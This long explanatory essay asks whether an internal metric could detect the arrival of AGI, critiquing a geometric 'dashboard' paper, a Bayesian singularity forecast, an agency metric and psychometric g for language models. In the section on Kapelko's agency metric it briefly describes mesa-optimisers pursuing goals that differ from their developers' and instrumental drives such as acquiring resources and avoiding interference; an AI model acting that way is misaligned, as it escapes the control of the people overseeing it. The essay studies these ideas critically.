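# Can a mathematical metric detect the arrival of artificial general intelligence?

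## What the claim says and what a detector would have to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad cognitive ability at or above human level, though definitions differ over how broad the ability must be and which humans set the level. People mostly judge whether a system qualifies by what it can do. Some researchers propose instead to compute a number from the system's internal structure and infer from it whether general intelligence is present. *Statistically Meaningful Geometry and Gauge Symmetry Breaking* (Cheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an unusually direct version, a "dashboard" of quantities calculated from a model's internals while the model works on a new kind of problem. If two of these quantities go to their extremes and a third then jumps by exactly 1.0, regulators and scientists are to treat the sequence as proof of AGI. A more ambitious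 form of the idea adds that such a number could change before the system's behaviour does.

A detector would be useful because people who follow the field disagree by years about when AGI arrives, and no existing measurement can settle the disagreement. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra or was about to. Neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). In March, Huang had proposed the ability to create a $1 billion company as a yardstick, but he did not mention it in September, as Roytburg (2026) points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and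 no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*), and asked whether Huang had a financial reason to announce AGI, since he sells chips. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has shortened his forecast but still puts AGI two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces a contract provision under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", which is too loose for lawyers to apply. The press later reported that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as having arrived when OpenAI had systems capable of generating the maximum profits due to its earliest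 investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. New terms in April 2026 made the payments between the companies independent of OpenAI's technological progress, and Willison takes this to be the end of the clause. Some government strategies also refer to AGI, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the choice of definition could change how those policies apply.

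### Training, and what there is to measure inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation that takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces other numbers. In a language model, the input is text converted to numbers, and the output is a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. The result depends on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers inside the calculation. Large models have many billions of them. At the start of training, the weights are random, so the predictions are effectively random too.

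Training is the process that changes the weights. The developers run existing text through the network and score each prediction with a quantity called the loss. For a single word the usual loss is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the word that really came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, and a perfect prediction gives zero. The training program averages the loss over a batch of text, works out by calculus how the average would respond to a tiny change in each weight, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

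new weight = old weight − η × (∂*L*/∂*w*)

Here *L* is the average loss, *w* is the weight being adjusted, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step a very large number of times. Later stages of training often reward the model for, say, a correct proof or a working program instead of for predicting text, but they also make many small corrections to the weights.

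If a network had only two weights, its loss could be drawn as the height of a landscape over a flat map, and training would move downhill. Researchers call this landscape the loss surface, and they use the same term for real networks, where the map has billions of dimensions. Around a trained network, the surface may be steep, so that small changes to the weights ruin the predictions, or flat in many directions.

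Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can compare a series of checkpoints to investigate when something changed. The weights at a given checkpoint are the same for every input text, but the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output, vary with the text.

An internal measure is a number computed from the weights, the activations or the loss surface, such as the total size of the weights or the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. A behavioural test scores what the system does or says. The loss itself is behavioural because it measures the error in the network's predictions, but the shape of the loss surface around a checkpoint is internal.

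The inside of a network might reveal differences that its answers don't. Imagine two networks that both add any pair of two-digit numbers correctly, one by looking up the answer among all 8,100 stored sums and the other by adding the units, carrying, and adding the tens. A test of two-digit sums can't tell them apart, but a look at their activations might well do so. Mitchell makes a related complaint about the examinations that AI companies cite, such as the bar exam: a high score doesn't show whether a system is reproducing its training data or has learned flexibly. But three-digit sums would also tell the two networks apart, with less work. The argument for internal measures is therefore strongest where nobody has thought of a behavioural test that would separate the systems, or where the inside of a network changes before its score on any test does. Some researchers prefer on principle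 to measure only behaviour. When Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of levels for AGI, they deliberately graded what a system can do and not how it does it, although Morris told Scientific American that the second question is scientifically important.

### From a measure to a detector

A measure becomes a detector when someone adds a rule that sets the value at which something counts as present. A common type of smoke alarm shines a light into a small chamber, measures the light scattered by particles in the air, and sounds when it exceeds a fixed level. By this definition, the $100 billion in the Microsoft contract was a detector too. So is the list of ten tasks that Marcus drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, under which success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality.

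Suppose the alarm's manufacturer lights 100 test fires and the alarm sounds for 95. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 95%. The manufacturer then runs it through 1,000 evenings of ordinary cooking without a fire, and it sounds on 30. Its false-alarm rate, the share of non-cases that it flags, is 3%. Neither figure means much without the other, because an alarm that sounds continuously has perfect sensitivity. Lowering the level at which the alarm sounds usually raises both figures.

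How often real fires happen matters as well. If a kitchen catches fire on one evening in 10,000, a false-alarm rate of 3% produces about 300 false alarms for every fire. Similarly, a laboratory that ran a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% on 1,000 checkpoints, none of them generally intelligent, should expect about ten false detections of AGI.

A smoke alarm's lead time is the interval between the alarm and the moment when someone in the house would have noticed the fire anyway. For an internal measure, it is the interval between the signal and the behavioural onset, the point at which tests of behaviour first show the capability. This interval can be measured in training steps, computing power or days. A signal that arrives only at the behavioural onset can be correct, but it gives no advance warning.

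The manufacturer could calculate all these figures only because it had lit the fires itself, so it knew when there was a fire without relying on the alarm. Such independent knowledge of which cases are real is called ground truth, and it is hard to get for AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told the magazine Information Age that there is no single test for AGI and probably never will be. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, found no "sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" for judging whether Astra qualifies.

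Johnson's remark also touches on construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. The smoke alarm measures scattered light, but its owner wants to know about fire. Steam from a shower also scatters light, and burning alcohol gives off very little smoke, so an alarm could detect particles flawlessly and still be a poor guide to fires. In the case of AI, as Johnson says, a high benchmark score shows strong performance on that benchmark, and inferring a new category of intelligence from it requires a further argument.

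The same gap exists when the measure is of something outside the machine. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues in Roytburg's article that AGI would show up in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, because each extra percentage point of economic growth raises them by roughly one point. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, enough to trigger a detector with a three-point threshold. But Halperin does not read this rise as AGI, and he attributes part of it to technology companies' enormous spending on data centres.

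### The five premises

Spelled out, the claim that a number computed from a system's internals could reveal the arrival of general intelligence rests on five premises.

1. General intelligence is a definite property, so that there is a fact about whether, or how far, a given system has it.
2. It has an onset, a point in training or in scale at which it first counts as present.
3. The onset leaves an internal trace, a change in something that people can compute from the weights, the activations or the loss surface.
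4. The trace precedes the behaviour and is specific to general intelligence: it comes before behavioural tests show the property, and it stays away when a model has merely acquired some narrower skill.
5. People can check all this, using knowledge of the true cases that does not come from the detector.

Each of these has its doubters. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejects the first. She told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people, because different problems call for different abilities, and some of these abilities interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. If she is right, there is no general intelligence for a detector to find, though it might detect something else.

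The second premise has lost some support among people who once took it for granted. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says OpenAI's founders expected a point in time that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that it "hasn't played out like that at all". He thinks most people's threshold will turn out to be around Astra, perhaps one model earlier or later. One could still choose a threshold on a gradual slope and call crossing it the onset, but its position would depend on who chose it, and there is no obvious reason why anything inside the network should change there. The onset may also be identifiable only in hindsight. The neuroscientist Anil Seth discusses the related idea of an AI "singularity" in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. He warns that an exponential curve looks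 steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it, so the feeling of standing at a turning point is poor evidence of one.

In one sense the third premise must be true. If two checkpoints behave differently on the same inputs, with the same surrounding software and the same random choices, their weights must differ. But it is unclear whether a number simple enough to compute would reflect the difference that matters, among the many others that training produces, and whether anyone could recognise that difference without already knowing from behaviour where to look.

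The fourth premise requires a detector to be specific to general intelligence and to give lead time. A specific detector with no lead time could still certify general intelligence, which is all that the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI required and all that Cheng and colleagues promise regulators. Someone who wants a warning needs the lead time as well. An early signal that isn't specific could raise repeated false alarms, since a network may reorganise itself internally many times during training as it picks up one skill after another.

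The fifth premise is about what people can know, while the other four are about intelligence and networks. Those four could all be true even if nobody could show that they were. A dashboard might then give correct readings, but its users would have no way to tell that they were correct.

### A strong claim and a weak one

Everything so far concerns the strong claim, that an internal measure can detect AGI. The weak claim is that an internal measure can detect one named capability before it shows in behaviour. That capability might be adding numbers correctly, continuing a pattern from earlier in a text, or something with practical consequences, such as breaking into a computer network.

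Some premises of the weak claim are easy to satisfy. A test defines the capability, and the onset is the checkpoint at which the score passes an agreed mark. For a small network, researchers can also produce plenty of ground truth by training it a hundred times under varying conditions and noting which runs develop the capability. They can then count the detector's hits and false alarms, and test whether the capability leaves a trace that comes early and belongs to it alone. The strong claim has no such supply of cases, because there is no collection of systems that everyone agrees are generally intelligent, and the first arrival of AGI, if it is an event at all, will happen only once.

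Success with the weak claim might support the strong one if general intelligence is made up of capabilities that each leave an early trace. An AGI detector would then be a set of separate alarms with a rule about how many have to sound, and people would still have to agree on the capabilities and the number. If general intelligence is instead a single thing beyond particular skills, experiments on those skills have not yet examined an instance of it, and getting from the weak claim to the strong one would take a separate argument. A laboratory that wants to know whether its next model will be able to attack computer networks needs only the weak claim, while a regulator who wants a certificate of AGI needs the strong one.

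## Formulas offered as proof of general intelligence

Cheng and colleagues tried to supply such a certificate. Their paper mostly uses differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, and one of its four authors is Shing-Tung Yau, who won the Fields Medal for his work in that subject. The decisive steps need little more than averages, squares and small tables of numbers, so a reader who can't follow the geometry can still check most of them by hand.

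### The case for a geometric test

Cheng and colleagues use the word computation for adjustment within a fixed stock of concepts. They reserve the word intelligence for cases where a system enlarges that stock by itself to explain something it previously had no means of expressing. Their historical example of the event they want to detect is Kepler's ellipse. Earlier astronomers explained the planets with circles, and when the predictions went wrong they could adjust the circles or add more. Kepler replaced the circles with an ellipse.

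A formula that registered such events directly would have advantages over a test score, which can't reliably separate the two activities. Mitchell's complaint about the bar exam is similar. Nobody would have to invent exam questions that the model had never seen, or settle which human professions it must match. The derivation also gives a signal of the same size for every system, so a regulator could apply one rule to all of them. The account would also explain why discoveries can seem sudden, since it holds that pressure builds up out of sight until the old framework gives way.

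The theory centers on the Fisher information matrix. Fisher information measures how strongly a model's probabilities respond to a small change in one of its settings. For a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, it equals 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)). A fair coin has a Fisher information of 4, while a coin with a 90% chance of heads has about 11, so a small change in *p* is easier to detect from tosses of the second coin. A model with several settings has a table of these numbers, called a matrix. Each diagonal entry describes one setting, and the other entries measure how much the effects of two settings overlap.

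Cheng and colleagues build their version from features, which are rules that assign a number to every possible text. One feature might score how fluent the grammar is, and another how well the text keeps to the topic. Suppose someone samples many texts from the model and records both scores for each text. The diagonal entries of the matrix are then the variances of the two features (how widely each score varies), and each off-diagonal entry is their covariance (how much they rise and fall together). In one of their examples, the matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2).

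The trace and determinant of this matrix matter later. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, here 2 + 2 = 4. The determinant is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3. A determinant of zero would mean that one feature was redundant because the others fixed its value. Such a matrix has no inverse, so a calculation that needs the inverse fails, much as division by zero does.

The argument begins when a model meets texts of a new kind, such as physics that follows laws it has never learned. The authors compare the probability *p*(*x*) of a text *x* in the new data with the probability *f*(*x*) that the model gave it:

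surprise(*x*) = ln(*p*(*x*)/*f*(*x*)) − the average of this logarithm over the model's own texts

If a text is a hundred times as common as the model expected, the first term is about 4.6. The next step is to find the weighted sum of existing features that comes closest to the surprise, as in ordinary regression. Usually something is left over. The authors square the size of the leftover, add it up over time and call the total Active Acausal Tension:

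tension(*t*) = ∫₀ᵗ ‖leftover(τ)‖² dτ

If the squared surprise is 10 units and the existing features account for 7 of them, the tension grows by the remaining 3 units per unit of time. It keeps growing as long as the features can't express the new law. This part of the theory is sound, since it is the familiar division of variation into explained and unexplained parts.

Next comes the geometry. The authors picture the leftover as pushing the model through a curved space of hidden directions, which they describe as changes to the weights that make no difference to the model's predictions. On a curved surface, paths that leave the same point can meet again. Two travellers who set out from the North Pole of a globe of radius 1 along different meridians meet at the South Pole after a distance of π. On a sphere of curvature *K* the distance is π/√*K*. Cheng and colleagues take the highest curvature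 anywhere in the hidden space, *K*max, and arrive at a critical value for the tension:

*T*crit = π²/*K*max

They argue that at this value the hidden directions shrink to nothing and cause the visible features to vanish too. The rows of the example matrix become (2, 2) and (2, 2), so its determinant is zero and it has no inverse. In their account, the model needs that inverse to keep learning, so learning stops. They describe a language model that repeats the word "the" while its processors report numerical errors.

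The model can resolve this only by turning the leftover into a new feature. The paper calls this a Gauge Symmetry Break, a term borrowed from physics. No combination of the old features could express the leftover, so the new feature is independent of all of them. The matrix gains a row and a column, and its trace, which the paper calls Structural G-Entropy, rises by exactly 1.0. In the paper's worked example, a model has a single feature for conversational syntax, with a variance of 2.5. It then learns a law of plasma physics, the matrix becomes diagonal with the entries 2.5 and 1.0, and the trace rises from 2.5 to 3.5. Under the paper's test for AGI, a system is generally intelligent if and only if the whole sequence appears. The paper also claims that a system cannot fake the sequence.

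### Why the jump is always 1.0

The rise equals 1.0 because Cheng and colleagues divide the leftover by its own length before they add it to the list of features. If the leftover has a variance of 9, its length is 3, and dividing by 3 reduces the variance to 9/3² = 1. If the variance is 0.0001, the length is 0.01, and the division raises the variance to 1. A major discovery in physics and a barely detectable pattern in the data therefore produce the same rise. If new features were given a length of 2, the rise would always be 4. Cheng and colleagues call the value "a universal geometric constant", but it results from their convention for scaling new features.

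The paper doesn't apply the convention to the old features, which enter the sum with whatever variance they have, so the trace depends on how people scale the features. The fair coin's Fisher information is 4 when *p* is a fraction, but only 0.0004 when *p* is in percentage points. In the worked example, a researcher could raise the trace from 2.5 to 3.5 by multiplying the syntax feature by about 1.18, without changing the model. Ordinary training could also raise it, because the variance depends on the model's current probabilities, which keep changing. The paper describes the trace as flat until the break, but nothing in the definition keeps it flat. Training proceeds in steps, so comparing two checkpoints shows only that the trace has risen, even if a real break is instantaneous.

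If every feature had a variance of 1, these problems would disappear. The trace would equal the number of features, and a jump of 1.0 would mean that this number had grown by one.

A small network that learns one new feature would pass this part of the test. For example, a network of a few thousand weights might sort whole numbers by size and then, on new data, learn to tell odd numbers from even ones. Parity is independent of size, or close enough, so the researcher adds it to the list and scales it to unit variance, and the trace rises by 1.0. By the paper's theorem, the jump doesn't depend on the number of weights. The small network could also go through the build-up and collapse that should come first, because tension accumulates in any model whose features leave something unexplained, and small networks sometimes reorganise abruptly during training, as in grokking, which a later section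 describes. The sequence doesn't measure the breadth of a system's abilities or compare the system with people. At best it would detect that a system had formed a concept, which is far less than AGI in the usual sense.

The "only if" half could instead exclude systems that are generally intelligent. A broadly capable system might solve a thousand unfamiliar problems with concepts it already has, as an experienced doctor does with most new patients. Its list of features would never grow, so it would fail the test.

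The paper acknowledges that a new feature can be spurious. A model might turn a coincidence in its data into a feature that is just as independent of the old ones as the ellipse was of the circle. The paper proposes two filters to separate discoveries from what it calls "malignant hallucinations". One concerns the energy that the change requires. The other is a causal check in the tradition of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his theory of cause and effect. However, the test for AGI omits the causal check, so a model that had learned a coincidence could still be certified as AGI. Restoring the check would help, but the check would then be what identifies discoveries, and the jump of 1.0 would add very little.

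### Whether the collapse has to happen

These objections grant that the tension leads to a collapse and the collapse to a new feature, but the paper's own numbers cast doubt on that sequence. In the plasma example, the variance of the syntax feature stays at 2.5 right up to the break. The determinant of a matrix with one entry is that entry, so here it is 2.5 and the inverse is 0.4. The collapse that is supposed to trigger the break has not happened. In the example with two features, the matrix has collapsed, since its rows are (2, 2) and (2, 2) and its determinant is 0. Adding an independent feature with variance 1 doesn't repair this, because the enlarged matrix has a determinant of 0 × 1 = 0. Its trace rises from 4 to 5, but the model remains as stuck as before.

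The last line of the derivation of the critical value contains a slip. Multiplying the squared distance, π²/*K*max, by *K*max gives π², but the result is written as π²/*K*max. Leaving out the multiplication would fix this. A deeper problem is that tension and distance are different quantities. Suppose the size of the leftover is the speed at which the model moves through the hidden space. Distance is then speed × time, and tension is speed² × time. With *K*max = 1, the critical distance is π. A model reaches it with a tension of about 3.1 at speed 1 and about 6.3 at speed 2, so there is no single critical tension that a dashboard could track.

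It is also unclear why the paths should meet at all. A maximum curvature limits how soon they can meet but does not guarantee that they ever will. On a wide plain with one small round hill, for example, the maximum curvature is positive because the top of the hill is curved, but two straight roads that diverge elsewhere on the plain never meet again. Guaranteeing a meeting would require a minimum curvature above zero, and at the step in the proof where this matters, an inequality points the wrong way.

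Even where paths do meet, the space need not collapse. The meridians meet at the South Pole, so longitude stops being a useful coordinate there, but the surface is as smooth as anywhere else and no area has disappeared. Cheng and colleagues infer from the meeting of the paths that the determinant for the hidden directions falls to zero. This determinant is calculated from how the predictions respond to changes in those directions. If those directions really are changes to the weights that leave every prediction the same, the determinant has been zero from the beginning and can't mark a particular moment in training.

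The collapse then has to spread from the hidden directions to the visible features. The paper notes that the product of the two determinants must stay below a ceiling. But if one determinant falls to zero, the product is zero whatever the value of the other, so the ceiling doesn't force the visible determinant to change. The paper adds that the features "are dragged into the contraction", but doesn't derive this from the ceiling.

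The last step is to show that a model in this predicament must form a new feature. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the features stay the same while the visible determinant goes to zero, and concludes that the explained part of the surprise would become infinite. The tension would then fall infinitely fast, but tension can never fall. However, one of the paper's earlier theorems says that the explained part never exceeds the total surprise, so it can't become infinite. There is therefore no contradiction, and the features may stay the same.

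A simple model, a straight line fitted to points on a curve, shows what can happen instead. Even the best line misses most of the points, and further training can't improve it. If the remaining squared error is 0.1 per step, the tension reaches 100 after a thousand steps and 100,000 after a million, but the line stays straight because no part of the training program can bend it. The theory is meant for models with far more weights than they need, but the line can also have extra weights if its slope is written as the sum of a million separate ones. There are then endless ways to change the weights without moving the line, but no choice of weights can make it curve.

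### Readings that nobody has taken

The numbers in the paper's definitions, proofs and worked examples, including the jump, are all assumed. The control engineer who watches the dashboard at the moment of a breakthrough is an illustration, as are the model and the breakthrough itself. No measurement of a trained network, even a very small one, supports the critical value or the collapse.

Taking the readings requires a list of features, which Cheng and colleagues treat as given. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, and without one the matrix and its trace can't be calculated. Two researchers with different lists would get different tensions from the same model, and might disagree about whether a feature was new or had been overlooked earlier.

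They would also need to know how probable every text is in the new data. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 words, and any collection contains almost none of them. For a text that never occurs in the data, *p*(*x*) is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The paper avoids this by smoothing, which spreads a little probability over texts that nobody has observed. Someone has to choose how much to spread, and for nearly all possible texts the surprise would mostly reflect that choice. This makes it hard to accept the paper's claim that the dashboard has no adjustable parameters.

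The tension is also limited because it depends on the data, the features and the probabilities the model gives to texts, but not directly on the weights or activations. If the two adding networks from the previous section give the same probabilities to every answer, and the researcher uses the same features for both, their tensions are identical, even though only one network carries digits. Taking the features from the networks' activations would make the measure internal, but the paper doesn't explain how to do this.

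If a new concept can form only after a numerical breakdown, as the theory claims, then small networks should break down before they acquire new features. Researchers could test this with a few dozen training runs, using features chosen in advance. There is reason to doubt the prediction, because the breakdown comes from the inverse matrix, and the update rule in the previous section, which most developers use in some variant, has no inverse matrix. A positive result would make the theory more interesting as an account of how networks learn, but it would support only the weak claim.

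### Formulas that claim less

In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) offer what they call the first metric for how close the singularity is, meaning the arrival of an AGI that surpasses people. They put the probability that AGI will arrive at 83% but decline to give a date. The metric uses seven public achievements of AI, including Deep Blue's victory at chess, AlphaGo's at Go, Watson's on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and a computer proof of a long-open conjecture in algebra. They assess each achievement against nine classes of ability, such as learning, creativity and the initiative to find interesting problems. Each class starts at a probability of 50%, and they use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to raise that figure as they add achievements.

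The result depends heavily on the inputs to Bayes' theorem. AlphaGo's success raises the probability of the hypothesis about integrating simpler abilities into higher ones from 75% to 92.3% if that success is four times as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false. If it were only twice as likely, the probability would be 85.7%. Lara and colleagues describe some of their starting values as subjective, and they don't derive a factor of four from any data.

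The final 83% is the plain average of the nine classes. Two of them are still at 50%, because none of the seven achievements is relevant to them, and a third is at 60%. Leaving these three out would raise the average to 98.5%. But if AGI requires all nine abilities, and they are independent, the probabilities should be multiplied, which gives about 14%. Which calculation is right depends on what AGI is, and the metric doesn't establish that. Lara and colleagues offer a forecast based on a list of past successes. They measure nothing inside a system, and no value of their number would show that AGI had arrived.

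According to some informal theories posted on forums, a system becomes generally intelligent when its energy, structure, information and feedback reinforce one another strongly enough to cross a physical threshold. These theories don't define a measurable quantity or give a value for the threshold, so nobody could build a detector from them.

The metric in Kapelko's *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) targets the mesa-optimiser, a part of a trained system that pursues its own goals, which may differ from the goal its developers trained it for. The metric therefore concerns agency rather than AGI. Kapelko builds on active inference, a theory in which living things stay alive by keeping surprise low, either by revising their picture of the world or by acting on the world. In this account, an ideal agent combines curiosity with empowerment.

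Curiosity rewards the agent for prediction errors, so that it seeks out situations it doesn't yet understand. Empowerment is the amount of information that its actions can carry into its future observations. An agent in a room with four doors that lead reliably to four different places has an empowerment of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no choices are enough to pick a door. If the doors are locked, or if each leads somewhere at random, its empowerment is zero. Kapelko argues that well-known intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding interference, fall under one or both of these drives, and adds them up as

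*A* = α × curiosity + β × empowerment + γ × goals of inner optimisers

To score a system, one would first infer a reward function that would explain its behaviour. A standard procedure then removes differences that don't affect behaviour, such as doubling every reward, which leaves an agent's choices unchanged. A short remaining distance between the system's reward function and the ideal agent's means a high degree of agency.

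Kapelko doesn't set the values of α, β and γ, and even their signs matter because the paper describes an agent that minimises *A*. If β were positive, the agent would try to have as little control over its surroundings as possible. The paper gives no cutoff below which a system counts as an agent, and no score for any actual system. Kapelko also infers that agency is likely to emerge by itself in large models, partly from an estimate that a network with 20 layers and 10 billion weights could represent the ideal function with an error of 10⁻³⁶⁰. That estimate treats a lower bound as an equality, and the error is far below the precision of the arithmetic that computers use in training. Even if a network can represent a function, training may not lead to it. Kapelko concedes that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds". Even a working agency metric would not measure general intelligence,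 since an insect has goals and some control over its surroundings but can do little else.

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, is more cautious still. He distinguishes intelligent organisation from the mere order of crystals and hurricanes by its useful internal structure. He measures useful structure as the information, in bits, that a system's internal state carries about the future conditions that matter for its survival or goal, beyond what its recent observations already contain. Acquisition efficiency is the gain in useful structure divided by the energy the system loses as heat while learning. Adaptive reach, a separate behavioural measure, is the system's average success rate over a range of environments.

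His example has three simple agents. Each sees two bits, one that determines the right action and one that is noise. One agent learns the rule, one memorises all four combinations, and one memorises only the noise.

| Agent | Bits stored | Useful bits | Efficiency | Accuracy in training | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 1 | 1 | 0.0625 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Memorises all combinations | 2 | 1 | 0.0417 | 100% | 0.54 |
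| Memorises the noise | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.00 |

The measure of useful structure distinguishes the agent that has stored only noise from the rule learner, which a count of stored bits would not do. But it gives the rule learner and the memoriser the same score, although an internal measure is supposed to detect the way they differ. Efficiency separates them, but its values follow from the assumption that the memoriser erases three bits per trial and the rule learner two, each using the least energy that physics allows. The clearest difference is in adaptive reach, but that is a behavioural measure, obtained by testing the agents in 1,000 environments with varying amounts of noise.

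Djordjevic sets no threshold and doesn't claim to detect AGI. He says that measuring useful structure in real systems remains an open problem, and that someone has to specify which goals count. He also avoids the mistake of treating learning as the only sign of intelligence. A trained system that has stopped learning gains no structure, so its acquisition efficiency is zero, but it may still be highly capable. He says the framework would lose support if a model's size, or the raw amount of information it has learned, predicted its performance in new environments better than useful structure does.

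## Scores borrowed from human intelligence testing

For more than a century, psychologists have scored general intelligence by giving many people many tests and studying how the results relate to one another. Researchers have recently applied this method to language models and, unlike Cheng and colleagues or Kapelko, have results for real systems. Because these results come from behaviour, they can't provide the early warning that an internal measure might. But they are relevant to the premise that general intelligence is a definite property, and to whether any score could mark its arrival.

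### One factor behind many tests

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if the tests seem to have little in common. A correlation expresses this tendency as a number. It is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 if they have no such relation. The average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. The numbers in this table are invented, but they are of a realistic size:

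| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shape puzzles | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Shape puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

All six correlations are positive, and four numbers reproduce them: 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for shape puzzles and 0.5 for digit memory. The correlation between any two tests is the product of their numbers, so for vocabulary and arithmetic it is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. These numbers are the tests' loadings on a single factor, which Spearman called *g*. The loadings can be calculated from the table alone. For instance, the square of the vocabulary loading is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8.

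Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variation that the factor accounts for, which is 64% for vocabulary but only 25% for digit memory. The average over the four tests is 43.5%. Real sets of tests usually average 40 to 50%, though they fit the pattern less neatly, and psychologists add narrower factors for groups of similar tests. The best-known scheme of this kind, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, has *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

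### Neither a mechanism nor a threshold

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern of correlations between test scores, from psychological *g*, a single mental capacity that would explain the pattern. Spearman believed this capacity existed and thought of it as mental energy. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that the pattern could arise without one. Suppose the mind contains 100 independent small processes and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5, roughly as they do in reality. According to a more recent theory, mutualism, abilities start out separate and help each other grow, as when reading builds vocabulary, which makes reading easier.

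The statistical pattern is well supported. Krakauer cites work in which different sets of tests produced *g* scores that correlated above 0.95, and *g* predicts results at school and at work. But a broad enough set of tests would also produce stable, predictive scores for Thomson's imaginary mind, because the total would reflect how well most of the 100 processes work. So the usefulness of *g* doesn't show that a single thing underlies it for a detector to find.

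The scale also has no point at which general intelligence begins. A *g* score shows only how a person compares with the other people who took the tests. The strength of the factor is also unrelated to the level of performance, since the correlations would stay the same if everyone gained 20 points on every test. And because the factor is extracted from correlations across many systems, nobody can extract it from a single system, which is what a detector for the first AGI would have to judge.

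The psychologists Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai propose an unusual use of "AGI". As Ilić and Gignac explain, the term would refer to the general factor itself, so weak models could have AGI as well as strong ones. This usage is consistent, but it would not help a regulator who wants to know when a system has reached human level.

### IQ tests for machines

An IQ test scores a person's answers on a scale where the average is 100. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe, computer scientists at Monash University in Australia, described a program of fewer than a thousand lines that could answer common types of IQ question, such as continuing a series of numbers. It scored close to the human average on several published tests. Nobody would have called it generally intelligent, because it could do little else.

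After IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a harder test. Experts would write a new set of IQ questions, and a truly intelligent machine would have to answer them without special preparation by its programmers. Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo replied in a 2012 article called "IQ tests are not for machines, yet", citing the small program as a reason for caution. An IQ test covers only a few abilities, and psychologists infer the rest from what people have in common. A person who continues number series well can almost certainly also follow a conversation and find the way home, but a program that does so may have none of these other abilities.

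The formal condition for carrying a test from one group to another is measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, explain it with a standard equation for the score on question *i*:

*X*ᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ × ξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the trait the test is supposed to measure, αᵢ reflects how easy the question is, λᵢ is the loading, and εᵢ is random error. Under full invariance, two test-takers with the same ξ have the same probability of every score, regardless of group. A weaker form requires only that the loadings match across groups. Psychologists routinely check such conditions when they apply a test to a different human population, as *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) points out.

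The condition can fail on a test of digit memory, for example. A person who hears twelve digits once and repeats them correctly has an unusually good memory. A language model has the digits in its input and can copy them, so nearly every modern model will get full marks. The question's loading is then close to zero for models, so it measures almost nothing in them. Sühr and colleagues compare the mistake to reading a robot's pulse with a heart-rate monitor.

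Most direct evidence of failed invariance comes from personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) collects examples, including models that refuse about 30% of the questions and models whose profile nearly reverses when someone rewords the prompt. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) reports that reversing the order of the questions can also change a model's answers substantially. These findings may not apply to ability tests, which have right answers.

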